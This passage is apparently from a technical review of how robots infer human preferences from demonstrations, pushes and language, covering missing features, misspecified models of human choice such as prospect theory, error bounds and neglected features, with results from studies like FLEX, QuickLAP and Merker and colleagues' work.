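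Varied demonstrations help. One demonstration may fit the laptop rule, but a second one with the laptop somewhere else probably won't, and eventually no wrong rule will fit everything the person has done. Bobu leaves open how much data would be enough. A household robot also may not see enough variety, because its owner may not rearrange the furniture between demonstrations.

The opposite error also occurs. When Bobu and colleagues asked people to keep the cup close to the table, most of them lowered it gradually, but the robot's formula gave the best score to lowering it to table height immediately. Although the robot had the right feature, a single demonstration didn't give a clear answer, and it took all 12 to get one. Low confidence can therefore mean either that a feature is missing or that the robot has the wrong idea of how people act, and the method cannot distinguish the two.

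### Supplying the missing feature

When a robot detects that it lacks a feature, one way to fill the gap is for the person to teach the feature directly. Bobu and Peng describe "feature traces", in which someone guides the arm from a position where the feature is strong to one where it is weak. To teach closeness to the body, you start with the gripper beside your chest and draw it away. Traces take far less effort than labelling positions with numbers, and they have produced rewards that carry over better to new situations. But you first have to realise that the robot lacks the concept. A trace that moves away from you may also move away from the laptop, so you also need to record traces in varied scenes.

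Language models can spare people some of this work because they have learned a lot about what people usually care about. In *Adaptive Language-Guided Abstraction from Contrastive Explanations*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2024) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o two paths for the same task, the user's demonstration and the path the robot currently rated best. The model proposed a feature that would explain the difference and wrote code to compute that feature. The robot then re-estimated its weights and planned a new path, and the process repeated until the robot's path was close enough to the demonstration.

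They tested this on a simulated arm that carried coffee near a laptop and a person. After training, they moved either the goal or the relevant object to check whether the robot had learned the right feature or one that was merely correlated with it. The scores below run from 0 for the worst possible path to 1 for the best. "Language model alone" means the model proposed both the features and the weights without seeing a demonstration.

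| What the user cared about | What moved after training | Peng and colleagues | Language model alone | Random path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from the laptop | The goal | 0.90 | 0.63 | 0.37 |
| Distance from the laptop | The laptop | 0.93 | 0.61 | 0.38 |
| Distance from the person | The goal | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.38 |
| Distance from the person | The person | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.38 |

The method did very well with the laptop but poorly with distance from the person, the feature that matters most for injury. For that feature, the demonstrations added nothing to what the language model would have guessed without them. These averages come from only three runs with different random seeds, and they can't be used to tell whether the model named the wrong feature, wrote poor code for the right one, or left the robot with bad weights. Still, a robot that scores 0.53 after the person changes seats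 has not reliably learned to keep away from people.

Comparing paths also doesn't resolve the original confusion between the laptop and the person's body. If avoiding either one leads to the same path, the robot's path already matches the demonstration and the search for missing features stops. In these simulations, the stopping test even used the true list of features, which a robot in somebody's kitchen wouldn't have. If the search did continue, the prompt asked for the single most likely feature, so the choice between the laptop and the person would depend on which one the language model rated more likely.

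### Saying what the push was for

Words can carry information that movement in a single scene can't. "Keep that away from me" refers to the person and not the laptop, even when the laptop is close by. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) applies this in a system called FLEX. The person types a correction, and a language model checks whether the existing features cover its meaning. If they don't, the model adds one. It can also broaden a feature, for example from laptops to all electronics, and remove features that seem irrelevant. The robot then learns the weights from demonstrations as before.

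The check for a missing feature therefore depends on meaning, not on how well the existing features fit the movement. In principle, this avoids the correlation problem. A robot with only a laptop feature could detect that "me" isn't on its list, even if the laptop rule explained every path it had seen.

In seven kinds of simple grid-world problems, FLEX averaged between 0.91 and 1.00 on the same 0-to-1 scale, while the add-only method of Peng and colleagues ranged from 0.59 to 1.00. In simulated arm tasks with five corrections in a row, the other methods got worse as they accumulated irrelevant features, while FLEX stayed accurate. Twelve participants who typed their own corrections rated FLEX significantly above the add-only method for understanding their intent (p = 0.006) and for avoiding unintended consequences (p = 0.047).

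However, nobody has yet tested FLEX on the body-and-laptop case. Its three arm tasks involved coffee near electronics, a candle near paper, and a bowling ball near fragile objects, so none of them depended on distance from a person. The language model also works from a written description of the scene, and its instructions forbid features based on objects that aren't in it. The example description for the coffee task lists a laptop, a bowl and a phone. Unless somebody adds the person to that description, the model has no object on which to base a feature for "keep away from me", so the robot still can't represent that preference.

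The language model also makes mistakes. When the researchers tested each operation separately on the grid-world problems, the model made errors in 9 of 105 trials when adding features, 6 when broadening them, and 4 when removing them. Removing the wrong feature could let the arm do something it had previously learned to avoid.

People can also mislead the system. In the arm tasks, a user wrongly believed that a bowl mattered and told the robot to go near it. This added a false feature to the list, which a later correction removed.

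Other recent systems use language to choose among features that the robot already has. *QuickLAP* (Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues, 2025) combines pushes with spoken explanations. When someone pushes a robot arm round an obstacle, they also move it further from its goal, so a robot that learns only from the push may infer that they care less about reaching the goal. QuickLAP uses a language model to identify which features the person is talking about, and mostly leaves the weights of other features unchanged. In a simulated arm task, this cut the error in the learned weights from 0.102 to 0.044. In a driving simulator, 15 non-experts taught the system more accurately with QuickLAP than with steering corrections alone (p = 0.040).

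This would prevent the false height lesson if both height and cup angle were on the list. If the angle were missing, the robot could at best recognise that the person wasn't talking about height. The explanation also takes time to process. Abi Nader and colleagues report that recording, transcribing and interpreting a remark took roughly three to six seconds, although they expect faster models to bring this below one second. At the current speed, an explanation will often come too late to change the trip under way, though it may improve the next trip with the coffee.

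*Masked IRL* (2025) applies a similar idea to demonstrations, using a language model to mark which parts of the scene matter. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, the robot asks people to compare paths, but the method assumes someone has already supplied the candidate features. Like the work of Merker and colleagues, it deals with features the robot can represent but hasn't been taught properly.

*GIFT* (2026) comes closer to addressing the correlation problem. It uses a language model to infer the intention behind demonstrations, then applies the learned reward to objects the robot hasn't seen before. Across more than 50 new objects, it made fewer mistakes than methods that matched objects by appearance or wording, including in deliberately confusing cases. But because it infers the intention from the demonstrations, it has to guess which object mattered when the demonstrated paths avoid both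 the laptop and the person. It also has no calibrated measure of confidence and doesn't abstain in uncertain cases.

The researchers seem to treat wrong rewards as a serious physical hazard in their experiments. Peng and colleagues restricted a real four-legged robot to safe zones during tests, in case a badly learned reward led to a drastically wrong action. The FLEX participants watched the arm in simulation because some rival methods produced erratic movements. The FLEX team later combined the participants' corrections with experts' demonstrations on a real arm, but nobody corrected that arm while it moved beside them.

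Language models are most useful when a person's preferences are ordinary. Peng and colleagues say their method works only where the model's predictions match what the user wants, and FLEX has the same weakness with personal or counterintuitive preferences. A language model can predict that someone doesn't want coffee spilled on their laptop, but it is much less likely to predict that they want the arm to stay on their left because they can't see well on the right. Unless they say so and the system can represent it, the robot may infer a more common reason for their pushes and keep approaching from the right.

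## When the robot assumes the wrong model of human choice

Even a robot with every feature it needs can misread someone, because it also has to make an assumption about how people choose, which may be wrong. The noisily rational model accounts for random mistakes, but people also have habits that consistently bias their choices, such as planning only a short way ahead. A robot that doesn't allow for such a habit will mistake its effects for a preference.

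Suppose someone guides a robot arm that is carrying a bowl of hot soup to the table. They think only about the next half-metre, so they set off along the straightest line, and the bowl passes close to their shoulder. If the robot assumes they considered the whole path, it concludes that they don't mind hot soup near their shoulder, but if it assumes they plan half a metre at a time, it learns almost nothing about whether they mind, because they hadn't thought that far ahead when they chose the direction.

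Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated the same mistake on a small grid with rewards on two of its squares. The simulated person looked at most four steps ahead, so they considered only one of the rewards and walked to it. A noisily rational person would have done so only if the other reward were not much larger. A robot that assumes the person is noisily rational therefore concludes that the two rewards are worth about the same, even if the person would much prefer the one they overlooked.

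### Caution about rare events

A robot can make a similar mistake about people's attitudes to risk. In 1992, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published cumulative prospect theory, which describes people as giving rare outcomes more weight than their probability justifies, and losses more weight than gains of the same size.

Suppose a robot needs to pass someone and lets them choose between two routes. The fast route saves ten seconds but carries a 1 per cent chance of bumping into them, while the slow route carries none. They choose the slow one. If the robot assumes that people weight each outcome by its probability, it concludes that a bump is at least as bad for them as 1,000 seconds of delay (10 / 0.01). But if this person treats a 1 per cent chance as though it were 6 per cent, their choice implies only that a bump is at least as bad as about 167 seconds of delay (10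 / 0.06).

If a robot overestimates how much someone dislikes being bumped, it only becomes more careful. But people can also overestimate the chance of knocking over a vase. The robot will then overvalue the vase, and may protect it by passing closer to the person.

In *Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes*, Tung, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this with a simulated robot moving among pedestrians. They ran each possible move 50 times to get a spread of outcomes, then had simulated users compare pairs of moves. When the users were sensitive to risk, a learner that assumed they averaged outcomes by probability made worse choices than one that allowed for prospect theory, even with more comparisons to learn from. When the users did average outcomes this way, the simpler learner did better because the other had more to estimate from the same data. Because the users were simulated,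 the results don't show how many real people are sensitive to risk in this way.

### Options the person never had

The robot can also be wrong about which options the person was choosing from. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, describe a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy packaging makes it the only one they notice. A cheaper packet with more peanuts is on the same shelf. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both concludes that they like flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

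This mistake can make a robot arm infer the opposite of what a person wants for their safety. In an invented example, someone with a weak grip guides the arm past their body. They want it as far away as possible, but they can only manage a path 0.1 or 0.2 metres away, so they choose 0.2. The software assumes they could have chosen 0.2, 0.4 or 0.6 metres. It leaves out 0.1 because the designer thought nobody would bring the arm that close.

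The robot starts with three equally likely possibilities: each extra 10 centimetres is worth 1, 0 or −1 to the person. With β at 1, the noisily rational model gives these rounded probabilities after one demonstration:

| Options the robot assumes (metres) | Person wants distance | Person doesn't mind | Person wants it close |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1, 0.2 (the real ones) | 49% | 33% | 18% |
| 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 | 1% | 27% | 71% |
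| 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 | 3% | 48% | 49% |

The person chose the farthest path they could manage, but it is the nearest one on the robot's list. The robot therefore concludes that they want the arm close, when they actually want it far away, and will plan its next path as near to them as its other limits allow. A second identical demonstration raises its confidence in this wrong conclusion from 71 to 87 per cent.

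Freedman and colleagues suggest that designers should err towards assuming too many options. The last row of the table applies this advice by adding the 0.1-metre path. The robot becomes much less sure of its mistake, but still gives the truth only a 3 per cent chance. To infer this person's preferences correctly, it would have to know which paths they couldn't manage.

Freedman and colleagues simulated people demonstrating routes across grids that contained lava. They gave the person and the robot different random lists of options, with 24 pairs of lists for each type of mismatch. The median regret was zero for every type, so the robot usually did as well as it would have with the right list. Mean regret was high only in the situation from the weak-grip example, where the two lists partly overlap and the best option is on the robot's list alone. It was 2.06 there, with a worst case of 24.7,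 compared with 0.23 when the robot's list also included everything the person could do. In one of the bad cases, the person picked the less harmful of two terrible routes, and the robot inferred that they were trying to spend as long as possible in the lava.

Random lists can't show how often real people cause this problem, but Freedman and colleagues also simulated one plausible habit. People may take the word "goal" to mean the place where a route must end, and so never consider stopping anywhere else. In the test grid, one route avoided the lava but ended away from the goal. The simulated person didn't consider it and demonstrated a long route through lava, which left the robot with a badly wrong idea of what the person wanted.

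### Reaching for the wrong cup

In *When Humans Aren't Optimal*, Minae Kwon and colleagues at Stanford tested the noisily rational model on real people, first with a survey about driving and then with a robot arm.

In the survey, 30 people imagined returning a rental car as the traffic light ahead turned yellow. Running a red light would cost $500, while stopping would make them late and incur a fee. The chance of the light turning red was either 5 or 95 per cent. Some questions gave that figure, some gave the record of 380 earlier cars, and others gave no information. People had eight seconds to answer in one half of the survey and unlimited time in the other. Most chose to stop in every condition, although driving on had the better average result when the chance was 5 per cent. When one option was better by a large margin, people picked it 93 per cent of the time, so they weren't answering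 carelessly.

Kwon and colleagues then fitted the noisily rational model and one based on cumulative prospect theory to the answers. On a logarithmic scale where lower numbers mean better predictions, the prospect-theory model averaged −5.7 and the noisily rational model −3.3 (p < 0.001). The two did equally well when the light was likely to turn red, so the difference came from cases where people were more cautious than the odds justified.

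For a self-driving car, the danger would be turning left across an oncoming driver who runs the light. The people in the survey erred toward stopping, so a car that expected them to drive on would have waited unnecessarily, which is slow but safe. Kwon and colleagues studied reckless drivers only in simulation, where the prospect-theory model again predicted better.

Next came the cup-stacking study mentioned earlier, in which a person and a seven-jointed arm built a tower from five cups. A stable tower earned 20 points and never fell. An unstable one took less effort and earned 105 points, but it fell 80 per cent of the time, so it was worth 21 points on average. The noisily rational model gives the stable tower this probability:

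P(stable) = exp(20β) / (exp(20β) + exp(21β)) = 1 / (1 + exp(β))

The predicted probability that a person builds the stable tower is one half when β is zero and lower for every other value, so no setting of β lets the robot predict that most people will build it. Yet 84 per cent preferred it in preliminary studies, according to the Stanford AI Lab's account of the work. Prospect theory can predict this preference because it lets large rewards count for less than their face value. For example, if someone values points at their square root, the stable tower is worth about 4.5 to them and the unstable one only about 2 (0.2 × 10.2).

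Ten people from Stanford, six of whom had worked with that kind of robot before, then built towers with the real arm. After ten practice rounds, each built one tower with a noisily rational robot and one with a robot that used prospect theory. They chose the stable tower in 75 per cent of trials, so the noisily rational robot often reached for the wrong cup and had to replan. With the prospect theory robot, people finished sooner (t(9) = 2.89, p < 0.05) and the arm travelled a shorter distance (t(9) = 2.24, p < 0.05). One participant complained that the noisily rational robot "tried to pick up the cup I wanted to grab".

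Kwon and colleagues count the arm's shorter travel as a gain in safety, because the arm moved further when it had to replan around someone. This measure is indirect, and they didn't report contact forces or how close the gripper came to anyone's hand. The robot also knew the points and the odds in advance, so it misjudged how people would choose, not what they valued. Still, the study is direct evidence that a wrong assumption about choice can send a real arm to the spot where a person is reaching.

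Assuming that everyone avoids risk would not solve the problem. Kwon and colleagues also had 17 people play a maze game. Twelve of them gave up a guaranteed 2 points for a 5 per cent chance of 25, which is worth 1.25 on average. Fifteen turned down a route that paid more on average because it carried a 5 per cent chance of losing 10, so at least ten people must have done both.

People also differ in how they respond to the same risk. In *Prospect Theory in Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, Lin, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked 10 people to hold the handle of a robot that would either carry their hand to a target or shove it to the left. A screen showed the chance of a shove, from 10 to 90 per cent. Five people tended to brace to the right whatever the screen showed, and the other five braced more often as the chance rose. One participant explained, "I trust myself more than the robot, so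 I always compensate in advance". A robot that learns from pushes could mistake this bracing for a wish to go right, although the experiment didn't test that. The sample was also too small for Lin and colleagues to estimate the prospect-theory parameters reliably.

### When guessing is worse than not guessing

Chan and colleagues measured how much it hurts a robot's inferences to assume noisy rationality when the person has some other bias. Their simulated people could be, for example, short-sighted, too optimistic, or convinced that they could control chance events. The robot watched them act in randomly generated problems and had to work out which of 64 possible reward functions they had. Its score was the log loss, the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave the true reward function, so lower is better. A robot that considers all 64 equally likely scores 4.16, while a confidently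 mistaken robot that gives the true one a probability of one in a thousand scores 6.91.

A robot that assumes people are noisily rational could end up so wrong about their preferences that it would have done better to ignore their behaviour and keep its starting beliefs. This is a reason for robots that work near people to start with a cautious estimate and be slow to abandon it.

A rough idea of the bias often helped. In many cases the robot did better when it assumed the right kind of bias but the wrong strength than when it used the noisily rational model. It also did better when it mistook one form of short-sightedness for another, such as assuming that someone gradually discounts the future when they ignore everything beyond a fixed number of steps.

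Chan and colleagues also found that a bias can make people easier to read. In a simulated lane merge, drivers placed one of four weights on keeping up their speed. Those who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way whatever their weight, so the robot's log loss in guessing the weight was 1.383, barely better than the 1.386 of a random guess. Those who planned only three steps ahead went off the road to overtake if they cared a lot about speed and merged normally if they didn't. That cut the log loss to 0.690, but the robot had to know exactly how far ahead they planned.

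These experiments used simulated people partly because researchers have no independent record of a real person's true reward function to compare with the robot's estimate.

### Whether a nearly right model is good enough

No model of human choice will ever be perfect, so it matters whether a nearly right model leads to a nearly right reward function. Hong and colleagues proved in one theorem that it may not, and in another that it will under certain conditions. In both, they measure the gap between the person's real behaviour and the robot's model by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average of log(p/q), where p is the real probability of the person's action and q is the probability the model gives it. If someone pushes left 60 per cent of the time and right otherwise, and the model predicts 50 per cent for each, the divergence is 0.6 ln 1.2 + 0.4 ln 0.8, or about 0.02.

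Theorem 2 is the bad news. It applies to any task with continuous actions, any model the robot might assume, any set of recorded actions and any tolerance, however small. There is always some possible person whose behaviour stays within that tolerance of the model in every situation, and for whom the recorded actions are the most likely ones, but whose reward function satisfies:

‖θ̃ − θ*‖² > ½ × (the largest possible value of ‖θ − θ′‖²)

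Here θ* is the person's true list of weights, θ̃ is the robot's estimate, and the double bars mean distance. The squared error is more than half the maximum possible between any two lists of weights.

Hong and colleagues illustrate this with an example in which an action is any number from 0 to 1 and a person's preferences depend on a single unknown weight, also between 0 and 1. People with a weight near 1 prefer actions near 1, and people with a weight near 0 prefer actions near 0. The robot records one action, exactly 1, and infers a weight near 1. But suppose people with a weight near 0 also hugely overvalue a range of actions around 1, one so narrow that they still behave almost exactly as the model predicts. If the recorded action came from one of them, the robot's estimate is about as wrong as it could be.

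Hong and colleagues call the construction adversarial because the proof places the quirk wherever the robot has data. A physical example would be a person who wants the arm kept low but has an irresistible urge to hold it at 73.2 centimetres, with no such urge at 73.1 or 73.3. The robot's data would also have to come from exactly that height. Real biases are unlikely to coincide with the data in this way.

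Theorem 3 excludes such cases by assuming that the person's behaviour and the robot's model are both strongly log-concave in the weights. Roughly, this means that an action which has started to lose its appeal as a weight rises can't regain it as the weight rises further. If someone prefers chocolate ice cream to vanilla, making the chocolate better will never switch them to vanilla. Under this assumption:

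expected ‖θ̃ − θ*‖² ≤ (2/c) × divergence

The divergence is now an average over the situations the person encounters. The constant c describes how sharply the fit to the person's behaviour worsens as the weights move away from the best ones. If c is 0.5 and the divergence is 0.01, the expected squared error is at most (2 / 0.5) × 0.01 = 0.04, or a distance of about 0.2.

A better model of people therefore lowers the limit on the error, but slowly. Reducing that distance from 0.2 to 0.02 would require dividing the divergence by 100. If quite different weights would lead the person to behave almost the same way, c is small and the limit is loose. At c = 0.005, the original divergence allows a distance of 2.

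Log-concavity can also fail in cases less strange than the 73.2-centimetre urge. Hong and colleagues give the example of a three-by-three grid in which going up is the best move when the weight is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not between 4 and 6. A robot that sees someone go up can't tell which range the weight is in, and may settle on the wrong one. Hong and colleagues warn that anyone who relies on the bound where the assumption doesn't hold could get a catastrophically bad inference without knowing it.

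The experiments were encouraging. The researchers recorded 10 people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad, and trained a program to imitate them. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash early. The robot had to infer the pad's position from this behaviour, using models of the player that ranged from near-perfect play to the imitation program. Its error shrank as the model got closer to the real players, and a small mistake in the model never caused a huge error in the inferred position. However, the robot had to infer only one number, and the program combined all ten people into a single player.

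For particular biases, the theory offers less reassurance than the experiments. If someone misjudges how their actions affect the world, Hong and colleagues show that the divergence is at most:

2 × A × R / (1 − γ)² × Δ

A is the number of available actions, R is the largest reward, γ is how much a reward one step later counts compared with one now, and Δ is the size of the misjudgement. One of the simulated grids had five actions, a top reward of 3 and a γ of 0.98, so a misjudgement of just 0.01 gives a limit of 750. The weight could only vary between 1 and 4, which makes that limit useless, so the evidence that such biases do little damage comes from the simulations.

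Hong and colleagues warn that a new environment can amplify a small reward error, so even a tight limit on that error does not limit harm. In the coffee example, an error of 0.2 in the weight on clearance may change nothing for one person but bring the cup 45 centimetres closer to another, and the theorem counts both errors as equal.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, argue that the difference between weights is the wrong measure of error. Suppose someone gives distance from their body a weight of 0.01 and the robot infers −0.01. The weights differ by only 0.02, but the person wants the robot further away and the inferred reward favours coming closer. Skalse and Abate instead use a measure that is zero only when two reward functions rank every way of behaving identically. Under the noisily rational model, an arbitrarily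 small change in the observed behaviour can produce a large error by that measure, and so can an arbitrarily small mistake about how much the person discounts the future.

These too are worst cases, because they allow for every possible reward function. Skalse and Abate note that restricting the possible reward functions might avoid some of them. A robot with five named features is already restricted in this way, but that helps only if those five features can express the person's real preferences. If they can't, the robot again has the problem of a missing feature.

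A wrong value of β does less damage. If the robot sees enough behaviour, the mistake only multiplies all the weights by the person's β divided by the β the robot assumed (*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). If someone's β is 2 and the robot assumes 1, their weights appear twice their real size, but the ranking of paths stays the same. After a single push, the wrong β can still make the robot far too confident. The scale also matters if the planner combines the learned score with a fixed penalty for coming near people. When the learned weights double, the penalty counts for half as much by comparison.

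### Learning how someone chooses

A robot could try to learn a person's biases along with their preferences, but behaviour alone often can't separate the two. Someone who moves soup close to their shoulder could have planned badly, or they could just not mind. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) proposes collecting behaviour on tasks where the reward is already known, and learning directly from these examples how to infer reward from behaviour. For a household robot, that might mean asking the owner to guide a cup well clear of a lamp and recording the attempt. If the cup still passes close to the lamp, the robot has reason to attribute that to poor planning.

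*Risk-Sensitive Theory of Mind* (Smith and Zhang, 2025) instead describes a machine that works out its partner's attitude to risk as they work together. In simulation, it coordinated better with partners whose biases were unknown than a machine that assumed they were rational. Nobody has yet repeated the cup-stacking study with a robot that learns each person's attitude to risk in this way.

The way people choose may also change as they get used to the robot. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that earlier methods for modelling human mistakes assumed people's behaviour stays fixed. It studies how to infer the preferences of someone who is still learning. A new owner may push the robot's arm clumsily in the first week but accurately after three months. If the robot gives all these pushes equal weight, it will still be acting partly on the clumsy ones.

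## When demonstrations leave important preferences out

A robot can have the right features and a reasonable model of how people choose, and still learn the wrong weight because its teacher was thinking about something else. Suppose someone teaches the coffee robot by guiding its arm past a seated colleague four times. They concentrate on keeping the cup level, and it passes the colleague at 0.2, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.6 metres. The teacher may not care how close the cup comes, or they may care a great deal but have been too busy keeping it level to control the distance.

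If the person cares about distance, then distance is an underspecified feature, which means it matters to them but their demonstrations provide little information about it. Unlike a robot that is missing the feature, this robot can measure distance and has a weight for it, but it has no good evidence for what that weight should be.

### Why more of the same demonstrations won't help

Merker and colleagues describe the problem by giving each feature its own confidence parameter:

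P(path) ∝ exp(β₁θ₁φ₁ + β₂θ₂φ₂ + …)

Here β₁ says how much attention the person pays to the first feature while demonstrating, θ₁ is how much they care about it, and φ₁ is its value along the path. Suppose the teacher chooses between two equally level paths, one with a clearance score of 0.8 and the other with 0.2. The model gives these probabilities that they show the robot the wider path:

| True weight on clearance | Attending to clearance (β = 1) | Not attending to it (β = 0) |
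|---|---|---|
| 3 (wants distance) | 86% | 50% |
| 0 (doesn't mind) | 50% | 50% |
| −3 (wants it close) | 14% | 50% |

When β is zero, the clearance term is zero whatever its weight θ is. Every weight then predicts the same behaviour, so the weight can't be inferred from any number of demonstrations. The formula also contains only the product of β and θ, so a distracted person who badly wants distance can behave exactly like an attentive person who cares little about it.

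Most methods use a single β for all features, so they cannot represent the distracted person. If a robot using such a method sees five wide paths and five short ones and assumes β is 1, it will find indifference to clearance about 36 times as likely as a weight of 3. Ten more demonstrations of the same kind would make it more certain. The coffee robot would end up with a weight near zero on clearance and take path A, 15 centimetres from whoever is sitting there.

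### Working out what the teacher neglected

Merker and colleagues' method relies on people keeping a feature fairly steady when they are attending to it. The robot first calculates how much each feature varied across the demonstrations:

σ² = Σ(φ − mean)² / (n − 1)

For the four distances above, the variance is about 0.057. If the cup had passed at 0.58, 0.60, 0.60 and 0.62 metres, it would have been about 0.0003. These figures are hard to interpret on their own because some features naturally vary more than others. The researchers therefore simulated teachers who attended to every possible combination of features. They built reference distributions by recording how much each feature varied when teachers attended to it and when they ignored it.

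For each set of features that the teacher might have neglected, the robot then multiplies together the probabilities of the variances it observed. Suppose the variance in distance is eight times as likely if the teacher neglected distance, and the variance in tilt is ten times as likely if they attended to tilt. If the robot starts by treating all four possibilities as equally likely, "only distance neglected" scores 80, "nothing neglected" 10, "both neglected" 8 and "only tilt neglected" 1. The robot therefore assigns a probability of about 81 per cent to the teacher having neglected distance alone.

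The robot next tells the person that it is unsure how to handle distance to them, and asks for more demonstrations that focus on it. Someone concentrating on distance may let the cup tilt, so the robot has to treat the two batches differently. For the first batch, it assumes a low β for distance and a high one for everything else. For the second, it does the reverse. It then looks for one set of weights that explains both batches. If it pooled all the demonstrations under one β, it could learn from the second batch that spilling coffee hardly matters.

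The variance test can fail to detect that a demonstrator neglected a feature. If the colleague's chair stands beside the only convenient route, every demonstration will pass it at about 20 centimetres, and the demonstrator will seem to have kept that distance on purpose. The test also assumes that features vary independently, which Merker and colleagues acknowledge is often untrue. For example, a person who carefully avoids a laptop may also keep a steady distance from its user without considering them.

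Another weak point is the filter that decides which features the robot asks about. Without it, the robot would ask people about trivial features, such as the distance to an apple. The researchers had OpenAI's GPT-5.2 keep a feature only if ignoring it would commonly lead to a clearly bad outcome, and drop it in doubtful cases. That is sensible for trivial features, but it could also discard a feature that matters only to someone with an unusual preference.

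### What happened with real teachers

In simulation, a robot arm carried coffee past a laptop and a person. A simulated teacher gave ten demonstrations while ignoring one or two of four features, then up to five more focused on whichever features the robot asked about. When the teacher had ignored one feature, the robot learned better rewards by asking about features it had diagnosed as ignored than by asking about random ones, and it did almost as well as a version that was given the ignored feature. Ignoring a feature didn't always do harm, since teachers who ignored height above the table still tended to demonstrate good heights as a side effect of attending to the other three features.

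However, these simulated teachers followed the same model as those used to produce the reference distributions: they either optimised a feature reliably or ignored it completely. The simulation therefore gives little evidence of how well the robot would recognise which features real people are neglecting, since their attention comes and goes.

Merker and colleagues then had 12 people guide a real robot arm carrying a mug. They told everyone to keep the mug upright, close to the table, and away from electronics and people. The robot asked for demonstrations without giving guidance, after showing its current best path, or by naming the feature it was unsure about. Each person gave three demonstrations per method for each of two neglected features, distance from the person and distance from the laptop. The researchers combined these with a fixed set of earlier demonstrations and measured how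 much the learned reward function improved.

| How the robot asked | Change in normalised reward |
|---|---|
| No guidance | −0.018 |
| After showing its current path | −0.016 |
| Naming the feature | +0.021 |

The choice of method made a small but statistically clear difference (F(2,22) = 14.94, p < 0.001). A score of 1 corresponds to the whole gap between the worst and best test paths, so naming the feature gained about 2 per cent of that gap, and the other two methods lost a little less. The researchers reported reward scores, not how far the resulting paths stayed from anyone, so the gain can't be converted into centimetres of clearance.

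Most of the gain seems to come from the weighting. When the researchers left it out of their analysis of the demonstrations that followed an explanation, the change fell from +0.021 to −0.017. When they applied it to all three methods, the differences between methods were no longer significant (p ≥ 0.183). Knowing what the teacher was attending to may therefore help the robot more than any improvement in the demonstrations. Naming the feature still matters, because otherwise the robot can't safely assume what the teacher was attending to. People often misidentified which feature the robot had wrong after watching its path.

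The robot always named the right feature in this study, so the researchers tested communication, not detection. They also told participants that all four features mattered, which leaves open whether the method can recognise someone who doesn't care about one of them.

Even a correct question could mislead people. Some took uncertainty about "distance to the laptop" as a request to show a safe working distance, and came closer than they had before. Others went as far away as they could. In the task about distance from the person, the average distance score was 0.412 without guidance and 0.418 with an explanation, but the spread between participants more than quadrupled. The tilt of the mug also varied 1.85 times as much between people, as one would expect if they had stopped concentrating on it. A robot that asks about clearance should probably make clear which direction it is unsure about,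 for instance by showing a near path and a far one.

### Asking people to choose

*Asking Smarter Questions*, a later paper by the same three researchers, replaces the extra demonstrations with that kind of comparison. The robot chooses the pairs of paths it expects to learn the most from, but this works badly if it starts out confident in something false. A robot that has concluded that clearance doesn't matter, for example, will use its first few questions just to correct that mistake.

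The researchers therefore edit the robot's starting beliefs. The robot keeps what it learned about features the teacher attended to, discards what it learned about the neglected ones, and assumes that irrelevant features have weights near zero. This leaves it most uncertain about the neglected features, so questions about them are the most informative. Across 20 simulated set-ups, this improved the reward score by 13.0 per cent over the standard method after five questions. The largest gain was 30.8 per cent after four questions, in a task where a robot arm carried a sharp utensil and the teacher had neglected both the distance to a person and whether the tip pointed at them.

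Twelve people then answered ten questions for each of two coffee-carrying tasks under every condition. Editing the starting beliefs improved the learned rewards (F(1,11) = 126.68, p < 0.001), and so did telling people which feature to focus on (F(1,11) = 71.92, p < 0.001). Doing both worked best. People rated the physical demand of answering questions at 3.8 out of 100, compared with 31.7 among those who had moved an arm to give demonstrations in the earlier study. That difference could matter a great deal to someone with a weak grip, who may be unable to demonstrate the path they want.

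As before, the researchers supplied the correct list of neglected features. The robot discards its learned weight for any feature it puts on that list. If it wrongly included clearance, it would lose a preference it had learned correctly and have to relearn it from the answers. Until then, it would be unwise to let the arm carry anything hot past someone.

A robot can also focus too much on one feature. In simulations with a single neglected feature, explanations helped at first, but the score declined as the questions continued. The robot was learning about the neglected feature without learning how to balance it against the others. For example, someone may want the robot to keep a cup well away from them, but not if it has to tip the cup to do so. One participant was similarly unsure "how much to prioritize" the named feature.

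### Adding words, or guessing the purpose

People could avoid some of this questioning by saying what matters while they demonstrate. *Masked IRL* uses a language model to mark the parts of the scene that an instruction concerns. The training software then slightly changes the other parts, such as the position of a table, and penalises the reward function if its score changes. If the person says only "stay away", the language model compares their path with the shortest one to work out what they were avoiding. If several answers fit, the system trains on all of them. *Masked IRL* performed up to 15 per cent better than earlier methods that combine language with demonstrations, and used up to 4.7 times less data.

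People may fail to mention the same preferences they fail to demonstrate. Someone focused on keeping a cup level is likely to say only "keep it level".

*GIFT* addresses a different omission, which is that demonstrations can't include every object the robot will ever meet. A robot that has seen people carry coffee round a laptop may learn to avoid laptops, when the point was to keep liquids away from electronics. GIFT infers that broader purpose by comparing the demonstrations with ordinary shortest paths. When a new object appears, GIFT uses a language model to check whether it plays the same role as an object from the demonstrations. If so, the robot scores the new object as though it were the old one. Otherwise, the robot ignores the new object. In simulation, GIFT picked the path a person would prefer more often than the next best method did, by 7 per cent in two simpler tasks and 20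 per cent in two harder ones.

Inferring the purpose behind a demonstration can extend a preference the person has shown, but it can't supply one they left out. If the robot decides that the purpose was to protect electronics, and a toddler later sits where the laptop was, that purpose gives the robot no reason to be careful around the toddler. A robot that confidently applies a broad summary of incomplete demonstrations could repeat the omission in every new scene.

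### Learning from what people do themselves

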